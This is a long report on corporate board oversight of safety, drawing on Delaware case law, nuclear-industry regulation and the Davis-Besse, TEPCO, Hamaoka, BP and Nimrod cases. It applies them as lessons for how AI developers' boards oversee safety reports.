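Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS. As a result, the regulator's report on pilot training and pilots' manuals both left out the program.

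The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for learning about safety problems, so their case didn't depend on whether the directors knew about that deception. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which handled risk, did not take it up. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and management wasn't required to report on it. Directors heard about it when executives chose to raise it, usually in connection with production or public relations. JD Supra describes an alleged "misplaced focus on rapid production".

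Boeing's board first discussed the first 737 MAX crash nearly four weeks after it happened, on an optional telephone call. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the directors considered an investigation of their own and decided to wait for the official ones to finish.

In September 2021 the Court of Chancery let the claim against Boeing's directors proceed on the grounds that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, and that it then treated the crash as a public-relations problem rather than a red flag. Boeing argued that it had complied with the regulator's extensive rules. The court replied that a board can fail to oversee a product's safety even when the product meets the regulator's requirements. An AI company could not expect to defend its board just by showing that it had filed every report on time.

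Boeing had given the shareholders more than 600,000 pages of records, and because they contained so little sign that the board discussed safety, the court could infer that it had discussed it little. The lead director had also told the press that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. The court wrote that those statements were false on the facts alleged, and the board's own records did not support them. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), a law firm's commentary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, advises boards to document their work in a form they can produce to shareholders.

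The case settled for $237.5 million without an admission of liability. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. The settlement also required the company to appoint a director with safety experience and an ombudsperson to whom some employees could take concerns.

### Relying on people who know more

Directors can't personally check a biological-weapons evaluation, and Delaware law doesn't expect them to. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or board committees. They may also rely on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, on subjects they reasonably believe are within the experts' competence.

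The law would probably have protected a director who relied on Anthropic's February Risk Report, because the report gave no sign that the filters were off on the contractor platforms.

Directors lose this protection when they have reason to doubt what they are told. In Clovis, the judge did not accept the defence at that stage, because the slides and the race with Tagrisso allegedly made it unreasonable to trust management's figures. Now that Anthropic has disclosed the lapse in its filters, a director who approves a later report without asking where the filters run would have a weaker claim to reliance. So would a director who ignores METR's published criticism of the February report. In both cases, weak reliance still falls well short of bad faith.

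Section 141(e) mentions reports by officers, employees and "any other person", and an AI model is probably not a person in this sense. This may be a problem for companies that have models review their safety reports. It is safer for a named employee or expert to examine the model's work and present it to the board as their own judgement.

### What a careless director pays

Delaware lets a company put an *exculpation clause* in its charter, under which directors owe no damages for breaching the duty of care. Large companies almost always have one. The clause can't cover bad faith or disloyalty, and Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* notes that oversight claims can therefore survive it. Under Delaware law, a director who skims a misleading model report and approves it is normally safe from damages unless they know it is misleading.

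Executives have somewhat less protection. In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The duty covers each officer's own area of responsibility, which for a chief executive is the whole company. Officers must gather information and pass red flags upward, but liability still requires bad faith. Since 2022, Delaware companies have been able to shield senior officers from liability for carelessness, except in derivative suits. At Anthropic, the chief executive, who approves each Risk Report, clearly has the duty of oversight. Whether the Responsible Scaling Officer has it depends on how the company has set up the post, because having "officer" in the title isn't enough to create the duty.

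Federal securities law is much stricter about the registration statement a company files to sell shares to the public. If the statement is materially false, directors can be personally liable to investors. Investors don't have to prove bad faith, but directors can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. A claim about safeguards could therefore expose Anthropic's directors to more liability in the prospectus for its listing than in a filing to California, even if the wording were identical. Investors would still have to show that the claim mattered to them.

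### Getting hold of the board's papers

Shareholders can rarely make specific allegations without access to internal company records. Section 220 of the Delaware code lets them demand certain books and records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. In Clovis, two demands produced about 3,000 pages, including the slides.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can now ordinarily get only formal records, such as board and committee minutes and papers that directors received in connection with an action the board took. They must describe what they want and why with reasonable particularity. They generally cannot get emails if the company has proper minutes. If it lacks them, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get any other record, shareholders need a compelling reason and clear and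 convincing evidence that they need that particular record.

The change matters for safety reports that reach directors for information only, as Anthropic's Risk Reports ordinarily do. If the directors take no action on such a report, the company could argue that neither the report nor the dissenting comments attached to it are on the list. The minutes would be on the list, but they might record only that the board received a report. Shareholders therefore have better records to work from when a board votes on a statement than when it is only told about it, which gives cautious lawyers one more reason to avoid a vote.

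### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*. OpenAI became one in October 2025, after about a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to a university class on AI and corporate law (Gadinis, 2026). Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

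This gives directors more freedom to delay a profitable model on safety grounds, but gives the public no right to sue them. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors meet their obligation if their decision is informed, free of conflicts and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Almost any considered decision to launch or delay a model would meet this standard.

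OpenAI's directors have a stricter obligation than directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, who may balance revenue against other interests. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. A director who overrode a safety concern to protect revenue would violate that rule, though the motive would be difficult to prove.

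Neither arrangement replaces the duty of oversight, so directors of a public benefit corporation must still have a reporting system and respond to red flags.

### Developers outside Delaware

SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, is a Texas corporation. Under a Texas law of May 2025, someone who sues the directors of a listed company must show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A conscious failure to look for problems, which can be enough in Delaware, might not meet that standard. The law also lets a listed company bar derivative suits by anyone with less than 3 percent of its shares. At a company as large as SpaceX, only a few investors could then bring one.

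Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, whose courts often look to Delaware decisions for guidance. Mistral is a French company, and French law makes a company's leaders liable to the company for faults in management even if they acted in good faith, which is, at least as written, a stricter standard than Delaware's.

### Will this law discipline AI boards?

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) found in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that by mid-May no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Oversight claims of any kind rarely reach trial. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, describes an $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers that went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to do so. The parties settled before the judge ruled.

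A lawsuit can harm directors even if it never reaches judgment. Once it survives a motion to dismiss, they face months of document requests and questioning under oath. The Boeing settlement was large, and the court's opinion was embarrassing. But insurers paid the settlement, so individual directors are deterred mostly by the risk to their reputations and the unpleasantness of being sued.

A more basic objection is that the duty protects the company. Harm to the public counts in a derivative suit only to the extent that it harms the company. The relatives of people killed in the 737 MAX crashes received nothing from the directors' settlement. The mismatch would be greater with AI, since a catastrophe could do far more damage than any developer is worth, and a dangerous gamble that turned out well would leave shareholders with no loss to recover. Shareholders may also be the wrong people to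 demand caution. In a paper described in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry that directors at OpenAI and Anthropic can override investors for the sake of a mission. If investors are unhappy with those boards, it may well be because they find the directors too careful.

An older rule of Delaware law forbids directors from knowingly having the company break the law, even if breaking it would be profitable. California's fines would be small for a large developer, but this rule makes them more significant to its directors than the amount suggests. A board that decided to send the state a false summary and pay the fine if caught would be acting in bad faith, and no exculpation clause would protect its members.

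The strongest argument against holding directors liable is that taking a lawful risk is not a breach, however large the risk. The Delaware Court of Chancery said in Clovis that overseeing business risk differs from overseeing compliance with the law, and courts are much more willing to hold directors liable for failing to oversee compliance. The suit over the hacking of SolarWinds, which Giunta and Suvanto cite in *Board Oversight of AI*, is a discouraging precedent for shareholders. The court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for an online software company, but dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or let the company break a law.

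The new AI statutes only partly change this. They set no maximum level of danger, so a board could knowingly approve a risky model without breaching its duty of oversight, provided the model was accurately described and within the company's framework. If the board ignored signs that the description was false, its conduct would be close to that alleged in Clovis. The duty therefore gives directors a stronger legal reason to care whether a safety statement is accurate than whether the model is safe.

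Delaware law also does little about dangers that nobody has noticed. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) considers companies that use AI to decide which warnings reach the board. If the system misses a risk, the directors never see a red flag, and failing to detect a risk has never been enough for liability under Delaware law. Developers already use models to search their own records for problems, as Anthropic did with its contractors' messages. A board that never asks what such a search could miss has probably not acted in bad faith, provided it has some real reporting system.

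Fan and Nguyen, who studied the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. This would settle in advance whether safety needs board oversight. Under *Marchand*, that question is argued only after the harm is done. The requirement alone would not make the committee ask good questions. Clovis, for example, had a committee responsible for FDA compliance, and its board spent hours discussing the trial.

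## How nuclear operators organise board oversight of safety

Delaware law calls for directors to have a reporting system but gives them little guidance on what a good one looks like. Nuclear operators have been building such systems for decades, especially since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Several groups inside and outside the company check each American reactor, and most can warn headquarters without the plant manager's agreement. Operators have still made false statements to regulators, at Davis-Besse in Ohio and at two Japanese companies.

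### From the reactor to the boardroom

Suppose a worker at an American plant finds a crust of dried boric acid on a pipe. Operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, so the crust means water has leaked. The worker reports it to the plant's corrective action programme, a system for recording and fixing faults that every American plant must have. Managers rate how serious the fault is, look for the cause and schedule the repair. They are part of line management, which runs from the worker through the plant manager to the chief nuclear officer, the executive in charge of the company's reactors. Line management passes up trends, totals and the faults it considers serious. It also has to keep the plant running, and a shutdown to trace a leak costs money.

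A separate team, called independent nuclear oversight, audits this work. Federal rules require a plant's quality-assurance staff to be independent enough from cost and schedule to raise safety problems, so the team usually answers to an executive at headquarters rather than to the plant manager. It might ask why the managers rated the crust as minor. It reports its audit findings upward, along with any dispute that the plant won't settle.

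Most American operators also have a *nuclear safety review board*, an advisory panel separate from the board of directors. Its members are senior managers and outside experts, often retired nuclear executives. They meet a few times a year, tour the plant, read the audits and tell the chief nuclear officer or chief executive whether they think the plant is getting better or worse. The outside members don't depend on the company for a career, but the company chooses and pays them.

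Every few years, a team of peers from other operators inspects the plant and gives its assessment to the chief executive. Many utilities' boards have a nuclear committee that considers this assessment alongside other evidence about safety. A well-run committee hears from the chief nuclear officer and, without management in the room, from the head of oversight and the outside experts.

Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work outside this chain. They are stationed full time at each American plant and can move around as freely as regular employees. They publish their findings, which directors can compare with management's account. The NRC also places each reactor in one of five public performance categories. For 2025, 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), so a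 director can't learn much from a top rating.

### INPO's private grades

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island, because they realised that one company's accident could ruin them all. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) followed after Chernobyl and does similar work in other countries. INPO's members pay for it, and its board consists of executives from the utilities it grades.

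According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a team of 15 to 20 people, including experienced staff from other utilities, evaluated each plant about every two years. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies, examined maintenance and engineering, and judged whether leaders tolerated complacency. Their standards often went beyond the law. The team then graded the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The scale may have changed since, because IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union with members at a plant it calls NMP, told those members that grades ran from 1 to 4 and that their site had a 2.

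The chief executive heard the grade privately at a meeting at the end of the visit. The team also shared impressions too subjective for the written report, so that the company could act before measurable problems developed. INPO's procedure gave directors no automatic right to any of this, so a board that wanted the grade had to make sure its chief executive passed it on. INPO approached directors itself only if a company failed to respond. INPO's chief executive would speak first to the company's chief executive, then to the board if necessary, and could finally suspend the company's membership. Suspension would have made it harder for the company to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

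INPO now also monitors plants between visits. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place said that all the stations INPO covers began reporting the same data about three years earlier. Just under 70 percent of stations are in the group that needs the least attention, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. INPO also teaches corporate directors through Emory University's business school.

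INPO's evaluations of company headquarters may be the part of its work most relevant to a board. In 2007, INPO did these every four to six years at companies with several plants, and the subjects included how the company governed and independently oversaw its nuclear business. Place says the NRC doesn't typically look at corporate performance.

INPO and its members keep the reports and grades confidential and try to keep them out of lawsuits. The usual argument is that people speak more openly about their mistakes when a journalist, a competitor or an injured person's lawyer won't read the result. Chief executives may also accept a harsher grade if it stays private. But the public can't tell whether INPO is strict. In 1991 GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, looked into a concern that the NRC might be substituting INPO's work for its own.

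A few outsiders can see the evaluation reports. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can read them and look for anything that makes a plant harder to insure. INPO also encourages plants to show their results to NRC staff on site. If INPO discovers a defect that must be reported by law, it has to make sure that the NRC is told.

### The duty to be complete and accurate

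American reactor operators owe their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a stricter duty of accuracy than the state AI laws impose. Under 10 CFR 50.9 (*Completeness and accuracy of information*, 1987), the information an operator gives the NRC and the records the NRC requires it to keep must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Unlike the state laws, the rule has no exemption for reasonable mistakes made in good faith, though the NRC considers intent when deciding on a penalty.

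Operators must also tell the NRC, without being asked, about any information they identify as having a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another rule already requires them to report it. They have two working days to do so. An operator breaks this part of the rule only if it has recognised that the information is significant, so one that never looks for such information can't break it. Its other statements may still be incomplete, however.

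If this rule had covered Anthropic's February Risk Report and the company had submitted it to a regulator, leaving out the unfiltered contractor platforms could have been a violation, even though the people writing the report did not know about the problem. The company would have had two working days to report the lapse after someone discovered it and recognised that it mattered.

Another rule, 10 CFR 50.5, bars individuals, including contractors, from deliberately submitting information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that is material to the NRC. This covers information they give to the operator as well as to the NRC, so an engineer can break the rule by misleading colleagues who are preparing a filing. The NRC can ban offenders from nuclear work.

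Under 10 CFR 50.54(f), the NRC can also demand written statements, signed under oath or affirmation, to help it decide whether to change, suspend or revoke a licence. An executive normally signs them, since the rule doesn't require a director's signature.

### Britain and the international standard

British regulators have more control over the committee that advises a nuclear company on safety. Licence condition 13, which is part of every nuclear site licence, requires the company to set up a nuclear safety committee with at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the company's operations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation approves the committee's terms of reference and receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days. The company can reject the committee's advice, but it must first tell the regulator and explain why.

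This last duty would be valuable in AI because a regulator would learn whenever a developer overruled its safety advisers. Directors would also have good reason to find out before the regulator did.

The British regulator's Safety Assessment Principles, which guide its inspectors, also call on directors and other leaders to focus the organisation on high standards of safety. Under the principles, decisions that affect safety should be rational, objective, transparent and prudent. Inspectors can therefore question how a board makes decisions, including how it deals with dissent, as well as whether the equipment is sound.

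The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard on leadership, GSR Part 2, makes senior management, meaning the people who direct an organisation at the highest level, accountable for the system that manages safety, even if they delegate the work. They must also regularly commission assessments of the organisation's safety culture and of their own leadership. The standard lets each country decide which of these duties fall on directors. *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is clearer about directors, applying the idea of safety culture to everyone from the board down.

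### Davis-Besse: a video in the archive

A reactor vessel is a thick steel pot with a removable lid, called the head. At Davis-Besse, 69 nozzles ran through the head to hold the machinery for the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction. In 2001, operators of several similar plants found cracks running around their nozzles. If such a crack grew far enough, the nozzle could break off and shoot out of the vessel, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

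In August 2001 the NRC asked operators what they had done to look for these cracks. Operators that didn't plan to inspect a reactor's head by the end of the year had to justify running the reactor without an inspection. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in late March 2002. Refuelling then would take 34 days, whereas an outage starting in January would take 45 and require the company to buy more replacement electricity.

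The plant's staff sent the NRC five letters arguing that the reactor was safe to run. The company later admitted that the letters contained false statements. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) compares those statements with what the company's staff knew.

| What the letters told the NRC | What staff knew |
|---|---|
| Inspections of the head followed the plant's procedure for boric acid corrosion | The engineer who inspected it in 1996 had written that some steps "cannot be fully implemented" |
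| Staff inspected the entire head in 1996 | The engineer's own video showed that the small inspection openings made this impossible |
| Staff cleaned the head in 2000, so that a good inspection would be possible in 2002 | The engineer who inspected it in 2000 knew that substantial deposits remained |
| In 1996 staff inspected every nozzle except four in the centre | The same 1996 video showed that they could not have done so |

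The engineer who made the 1996 video reviewed and approved the letters containing the first two statements. Another engineer, who had watched the video in 2001, also approved the second letter. The internal reviewers therefore included the people whose work the letters misdescribed.

One of the letters also relied partly on the last of these claims, that the 1996 inspection had been nearly complete, to estimate how likely the reactor core was to suffer damage. The engineer who had carried out the inspection assured the person doing the calculation that the claim was correct. The resulting probability looked rigorous to anyone who didn't know where the claim came from. A director who reads that an AI model has a low probability of causing some harm should similarly ask which facts the number depends on and who confirmed them.

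The NRC let the plant run until the middle of February 2002. In March workers found that leaking coolant had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel of the head, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC later said it would have shut the plant immediately if it had known of the leak.

In April 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million for the damage and the false information. The NRC (2006) called this the largest fine in its history. In January 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue charges if it kept to the terms. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the penalty reflected the revenue the company gained by delaying the inspection.

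The NRC also took action against four individuals for deliberate misconduct. The Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) records that one of them, the manager David Geisen, received four months of home confinement and three years' probation. An NRC licensing board later lifted the agency's ban on his working in the industry because the NRC had not proved that he knew the statements were false, but his criminal conviction stood. It was difficult to establish what one manager knew, even with all the documents available.

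Most layers of oversight had some chance to notice the problem. In the years before the discovery, rust and boric acid clogged the filters on radiation monitors so quickly that staff at times changed them every day or two. Managers treated this mainly as a maintenance nuisance. The plant's quality auditors reviewed the 2000 outage and praised the cleaning of the reactor vessel head. The NRC's resident inspectors knew about the filters but did not connect them with a leak in the head. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. The company's own investigation found that management had put production first and done the minimum to satisfy the regulator.

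INPO's teams had been evaluating American plants for two decades when they began detailed visits on boric acid corrosion. These visits started only in 2003, although leaks had caused trouble in the industry since the early 1980s. INPO calls Davis-Besse a defining moment for the industry. INPO recommended that every plant discuss the case with its managers and investigate any abnormal condition it couldn't readily explain.

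The admitted facts don't describe any role for directors in the letters, but they record that the directors voted unanimously in November 2005 to accept the settlement. Even without a metallurgist, a board committee could have tested the claim that the entire head had been inspected. It could have asked the oversight team to watch the 1996 video and report what it showed.

### TEPCO: cracks left out of the records

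In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator announced 29 suspected cases in which Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection or repair records. The cases involved 13 reactors and went back to the 1980s. In many cases, staff had hidden cracks in equipment such as the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel. TEPCO also turned out to have rigged a leak test at Fukushima Daiichi by pumping air into a containment vessel so that it appeared to hold pressure.

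An inspector who had worked for a contractor, General Electric, had told the government in 2000. The investigation took two years, during which officials revealed his identity to TEPCO. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were out of service.

Many of the cracks posed little immediate danger, which seems to have contributed to the concealment. Japan had no rule for running a reactor with minor cracks, so reporting one could mean a long shutdown. Engineers who were confident the plant was safe decided that the regulator didn't need to know. After its own investigation, TEPCO blamed a closed nuclear division that the rest of the company rarely questioned. Staff at an AI developer could reason the same way about a test result they consider a technicality.

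### Hamaoka: the waves that staff left out

Chubu Electric needed approval from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, its only nuclear plant, which lies in an area where scientists expect a huge earthquake. The company had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. It told the regulator that it had generated 20 sets of simulated earthquake waves and chosen the one closest to the average. In fact, employees first chose the wave they wanted and then picked 19 others that made it look average (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026). A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208.

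The wave in the filing really was the closest to the average of the 20. The deception was in how staff had chosen the other 19, which a reviewer could discover only by seeing the simulations they had left out. The regulator broadly approved the estimate in September 2023. An AI developer could mislead readers about a model in the same way, by running a test many times and reporting only the convenient runs. Directors can guard against this by asking how many times the test was run and who decided which runs to report.

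In The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, suggested that the work was so specialised that the rest of the company failed to oversee it. Chubu Electric had a system for experts outside the department to check its work, but Wakasugi (2026), in *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで*, a software engineer's commentary on the committee's report, notes that neither this system nor the whistleblowing line worked. The company also had no way to verify the results independently, according to *為申請重啟機組竄改數據 日本濱岡核電廠營運商社長及會長引咎辭職*, a Hong Kong article from am730.

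The department had also hidden from senior executives how severely the regulator was criticising its work and given them an unrealistic timetable. From 2017 some executives, including Satoru Katsuno, then president, reprimanded staff when the review fell behind. The committee concluded that the reprimands gave staff a reason to withhold anything that might prompt more questions from the regulator. The staff also believed that the plant was safe and that they were doing the right thing. The committee didn't find that any executive had ordered the deception, according to Jiji Press' *「経営層が審査遅延を叱責」＝担当者不適切行為の要因に*.

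Employees raised concerns internally in 2019 and 2021, and a warning reached the top of the company but changed nothing. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that senior management dismissed the concerns. Jiji gives a more cautious account of the 2019 complaint, in which Katsuno heard of a plan not to deal with it properly and did not actively approve, but the committee thought he should have been more careful.

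A whistleblower told the regulator about the misconduct in February 2025, according to The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data*. After the regulator began questioning the company that May, staff overwrote some of the data. In Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026), the regulator's chairman says he suspects a cover-up.

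Chubu Electric made the problem public in January 2026. In September it withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. According to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), the company later asked Katsuno, who had gone on to become chairman, to return half of six months' pay, and a former head of the civil engineering department must return half of two years' salary. Kingo Hayashi, the president who resigned, kept his pay because investigators had not confirmed that he was directly involved.

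### What AI companies can and can't copy

AI companies could adopt several of these arrangements without waiting for better science. They could have their safety auditors report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, put outside experts on an advisory panel and let those experts speak to directors privately. A board could also adopt its own version of the British rule by requiring management to tell the board in writing whenever management rejects the panel's advice.

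The three cases suggest that a board also needs a complaints channel that management can't close. No board or review panel uncovered any of the three problems. A worker discovered the one at Davis-Besse during an outage, and people who went to the government exposed those at TEPCO and Chubu Electric. Anthropic's rule that complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer go straight to a director is safer than Chubu Electric's arrangement proved to be in 2019. It would be safer still if directors could have someone outside management investigate.

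Other parts of the nuclear system depend on conditions that AI lacks. Reactor physics is largely settled. Engineers in 2001 already knew that boric acid corrodes steel, and the question of whether the reactor head was clean had a definite answer. No comparable theory links an AI model's test results to its behaviour in the world, so experienced reviewers from another developer might examine the same evidence and reasonably disagree about how dangerous the model is.

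INPO can also compare a plant with dozens of others that report the same data, and its staff can learn from decades of records. AI developers release new models every few months, so a model is usually replaced before there is a long record of its behaviour. The standards body that developers are planning would have to start with much weaker comparisons.

None of the AI laws described earlier puts a permanent government inspector inside a developer. The nuclear cases show that inspectors can miss a great deal, but their presence makes it riskier to report an inspection that never happened. Without such inspectors, an AI regulator and the developer's board both depend more on what the company chooses to write down.

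Shared insurance may be the hardest part to reproduce. American reactor operators all contribute to a common fund if an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own coverage, and their mutual insurer reads INPO's reports. Each company therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected strictly. Frontier developers have no such pool, and they compete directly for customers and staff. Competition is already making cooperation harder in the nuclear industry. Place says INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements with some developers of new reactors, who will not discuss their designs without them.

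## Board oversight of safety in oil, aviation and electricity

The board of a nuclear company can hear from its own auditors, outside experts and visiting peers. Leaders in other dangerous industries have often had less information. BP's leaders tracked injury figures, which revealed little about the danger of an explosion. Britain's Ministry of Defence relied on a safety document that passed through three organisations without anyone properly checking it. Two American schemes try to make responsibility clearer. Federal aviation rules make one executive answerable for safety, and California gives power companies a financial incentive to have a board safety committee.

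### BP: the wrong kind of safety record

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its leader, former secretary of state James Baker, had eleven members and examined all five of BP's American refineries. BP paid for the review, but the CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, wrote in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt* that the panel had been thorough and independent.

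BP had worked hard on *personal safety*, which means protecting individual workers from accidents such as falls, burns and car crashes, and its injury rates had improved a great deal. Izundu, in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes the panel's central finding that BP mistook this improvement for a sign that its *process safety* was acceptable. Process safety means keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment so that they don't burn, explode or poison people.

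Worker injuries and major equipment accidents have different causes. Handrails, gloves and driving rules reduce injuries, but they do not fix a faulty gauge on a tower full of fuel. A refinery can therefore have fewer injuries each year while its equipment gets more dangerous. Injuries are also common enough for managers to see within months whether a safety campaign is working, which makes the injury rate an attractive number to report to a board.

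Counting explosions instead wouldn't help much, because they are so rare. Suppose one refinery has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic explosion each year and another has a 10 percent chance. The safer refinery has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without an explosion, and the more dangerous one still has a 35 percent chance. A director who initially thought a refinery was equally likely to be either kind should, after ten years without an explosion, still think there is about a 28 percent chance that it is the dangerous kind.

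### Leading and lagging indicators

A *lagging indicator* counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries, fires or leaks. A *leading indicator* measures whether the protections against harm are working, such as the number of safety valves overdue for inspection, the number of alarms staff have switched off, or the share of audit findings that nobody has fixed. The Baker panel told BP to develop both kinds for process safety.

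In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that arranges these measures in four tiers. The first tier counts the most serious leaks, the second counts smaller leaks, the third counts occasions when a safety device had to act, and the fourth covers everyday matters such as late maintenance. Events in the lower tiers are more frequent, so trends show up sooner, but their connection with a disaster is less certain, since many late inspections would have found nothing wrong.

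Leading indicators are also easy to game. If managers earn a bonus for having no overdue inspections, they may earn it by making the inspections shorter. Directors who receive such a number need someone to examine a few of the inspections.

For an AI developer, the number of known cases in which someone used a model to do serious harm is a lagging indicator. It could stay at zero for years at a careless company. A leading indicator might be the share of a company's platforms on which its safety filters are running, or how often testers posing as ordinary users get a dangerous request past them. The share of platforms with filters could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms, but only if the company had calculated it from a complete list of its platforms.

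### What the panel asked of BP's board

The panel made ten recommendations. Most concerned management, but in one the panel told the board to monitor how BP carried out the others and how its refineries performed on process safety. The board was to hire an independent monitor to report to it annually for at least five years. BP chose L. Duane Wilson, who had served on the panel and so already knew the refineries. The board should also report publicly on progress, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*.

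Under this arrangement, refinery managers could not decide what the directors heard about the repairs. Public reports also made it harder for the board to lose interest after press coverage faded. The CSB separately asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, which would give the board at least one member who could recognize an inadequate answer even when it sounded reassuring.

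The monitor covered only the American refineries. In April 2010, while he was still reporting, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a day's work, so people in another part of the business were still celebrating the same kind of number five years after Texas City. An AI company that fixes a weakness in its oversight of biological risk should check whether its cybersecurity team has the same weakness.

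In 2012 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, turned lessons of this kind into general advice for directors in *Corporate governance for process safety*. The guidance encourages every director and chief executive of a company with major hazards to answer questions about their own knowledge and awareness. It groups their responsibilities under leadership and culture, risk awareness, information, competence and action. In practice, directors should know which accidents could destroy the company and what prevents them, and make sure they hear bad news.

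Companies don't have to follow the OECD's guidance, and a self-assessment is reliable only if the person completing it answers honestly. British regulators have made the guidance more useful by drawing on it themselves. The COMAH Competent Authorities, which regulate sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, combined it with lessons from Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and other accidents in their *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool* (2022). The tool helps them examine how well the leaders of those sites understand their own risks. Directors who have never considered the OECD's questions may therefore have to answer similar ones from an inspector.

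In separate advice, the OECD asks senior leaders to ensure that the company promptly fixes the problems audits find and investigates near misses as well as accidents. Near misses, like leading indicators, are statistically useful because they are much more common than disasters. If an AI company finds that a filter was off but nobody exploited the gap, that is a near miss, and a board that hears only about actual misuse would not learn of it.

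### Nimrod: nobody read the whole thing

In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct near the wing. The design flaw was decades old, and a *safety case* that the Ministry of Defence had recently paid for should have caught it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

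The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the 2006 crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the aircraft's safety case, which three organisations had handled, "a lamentable job from start to finish".

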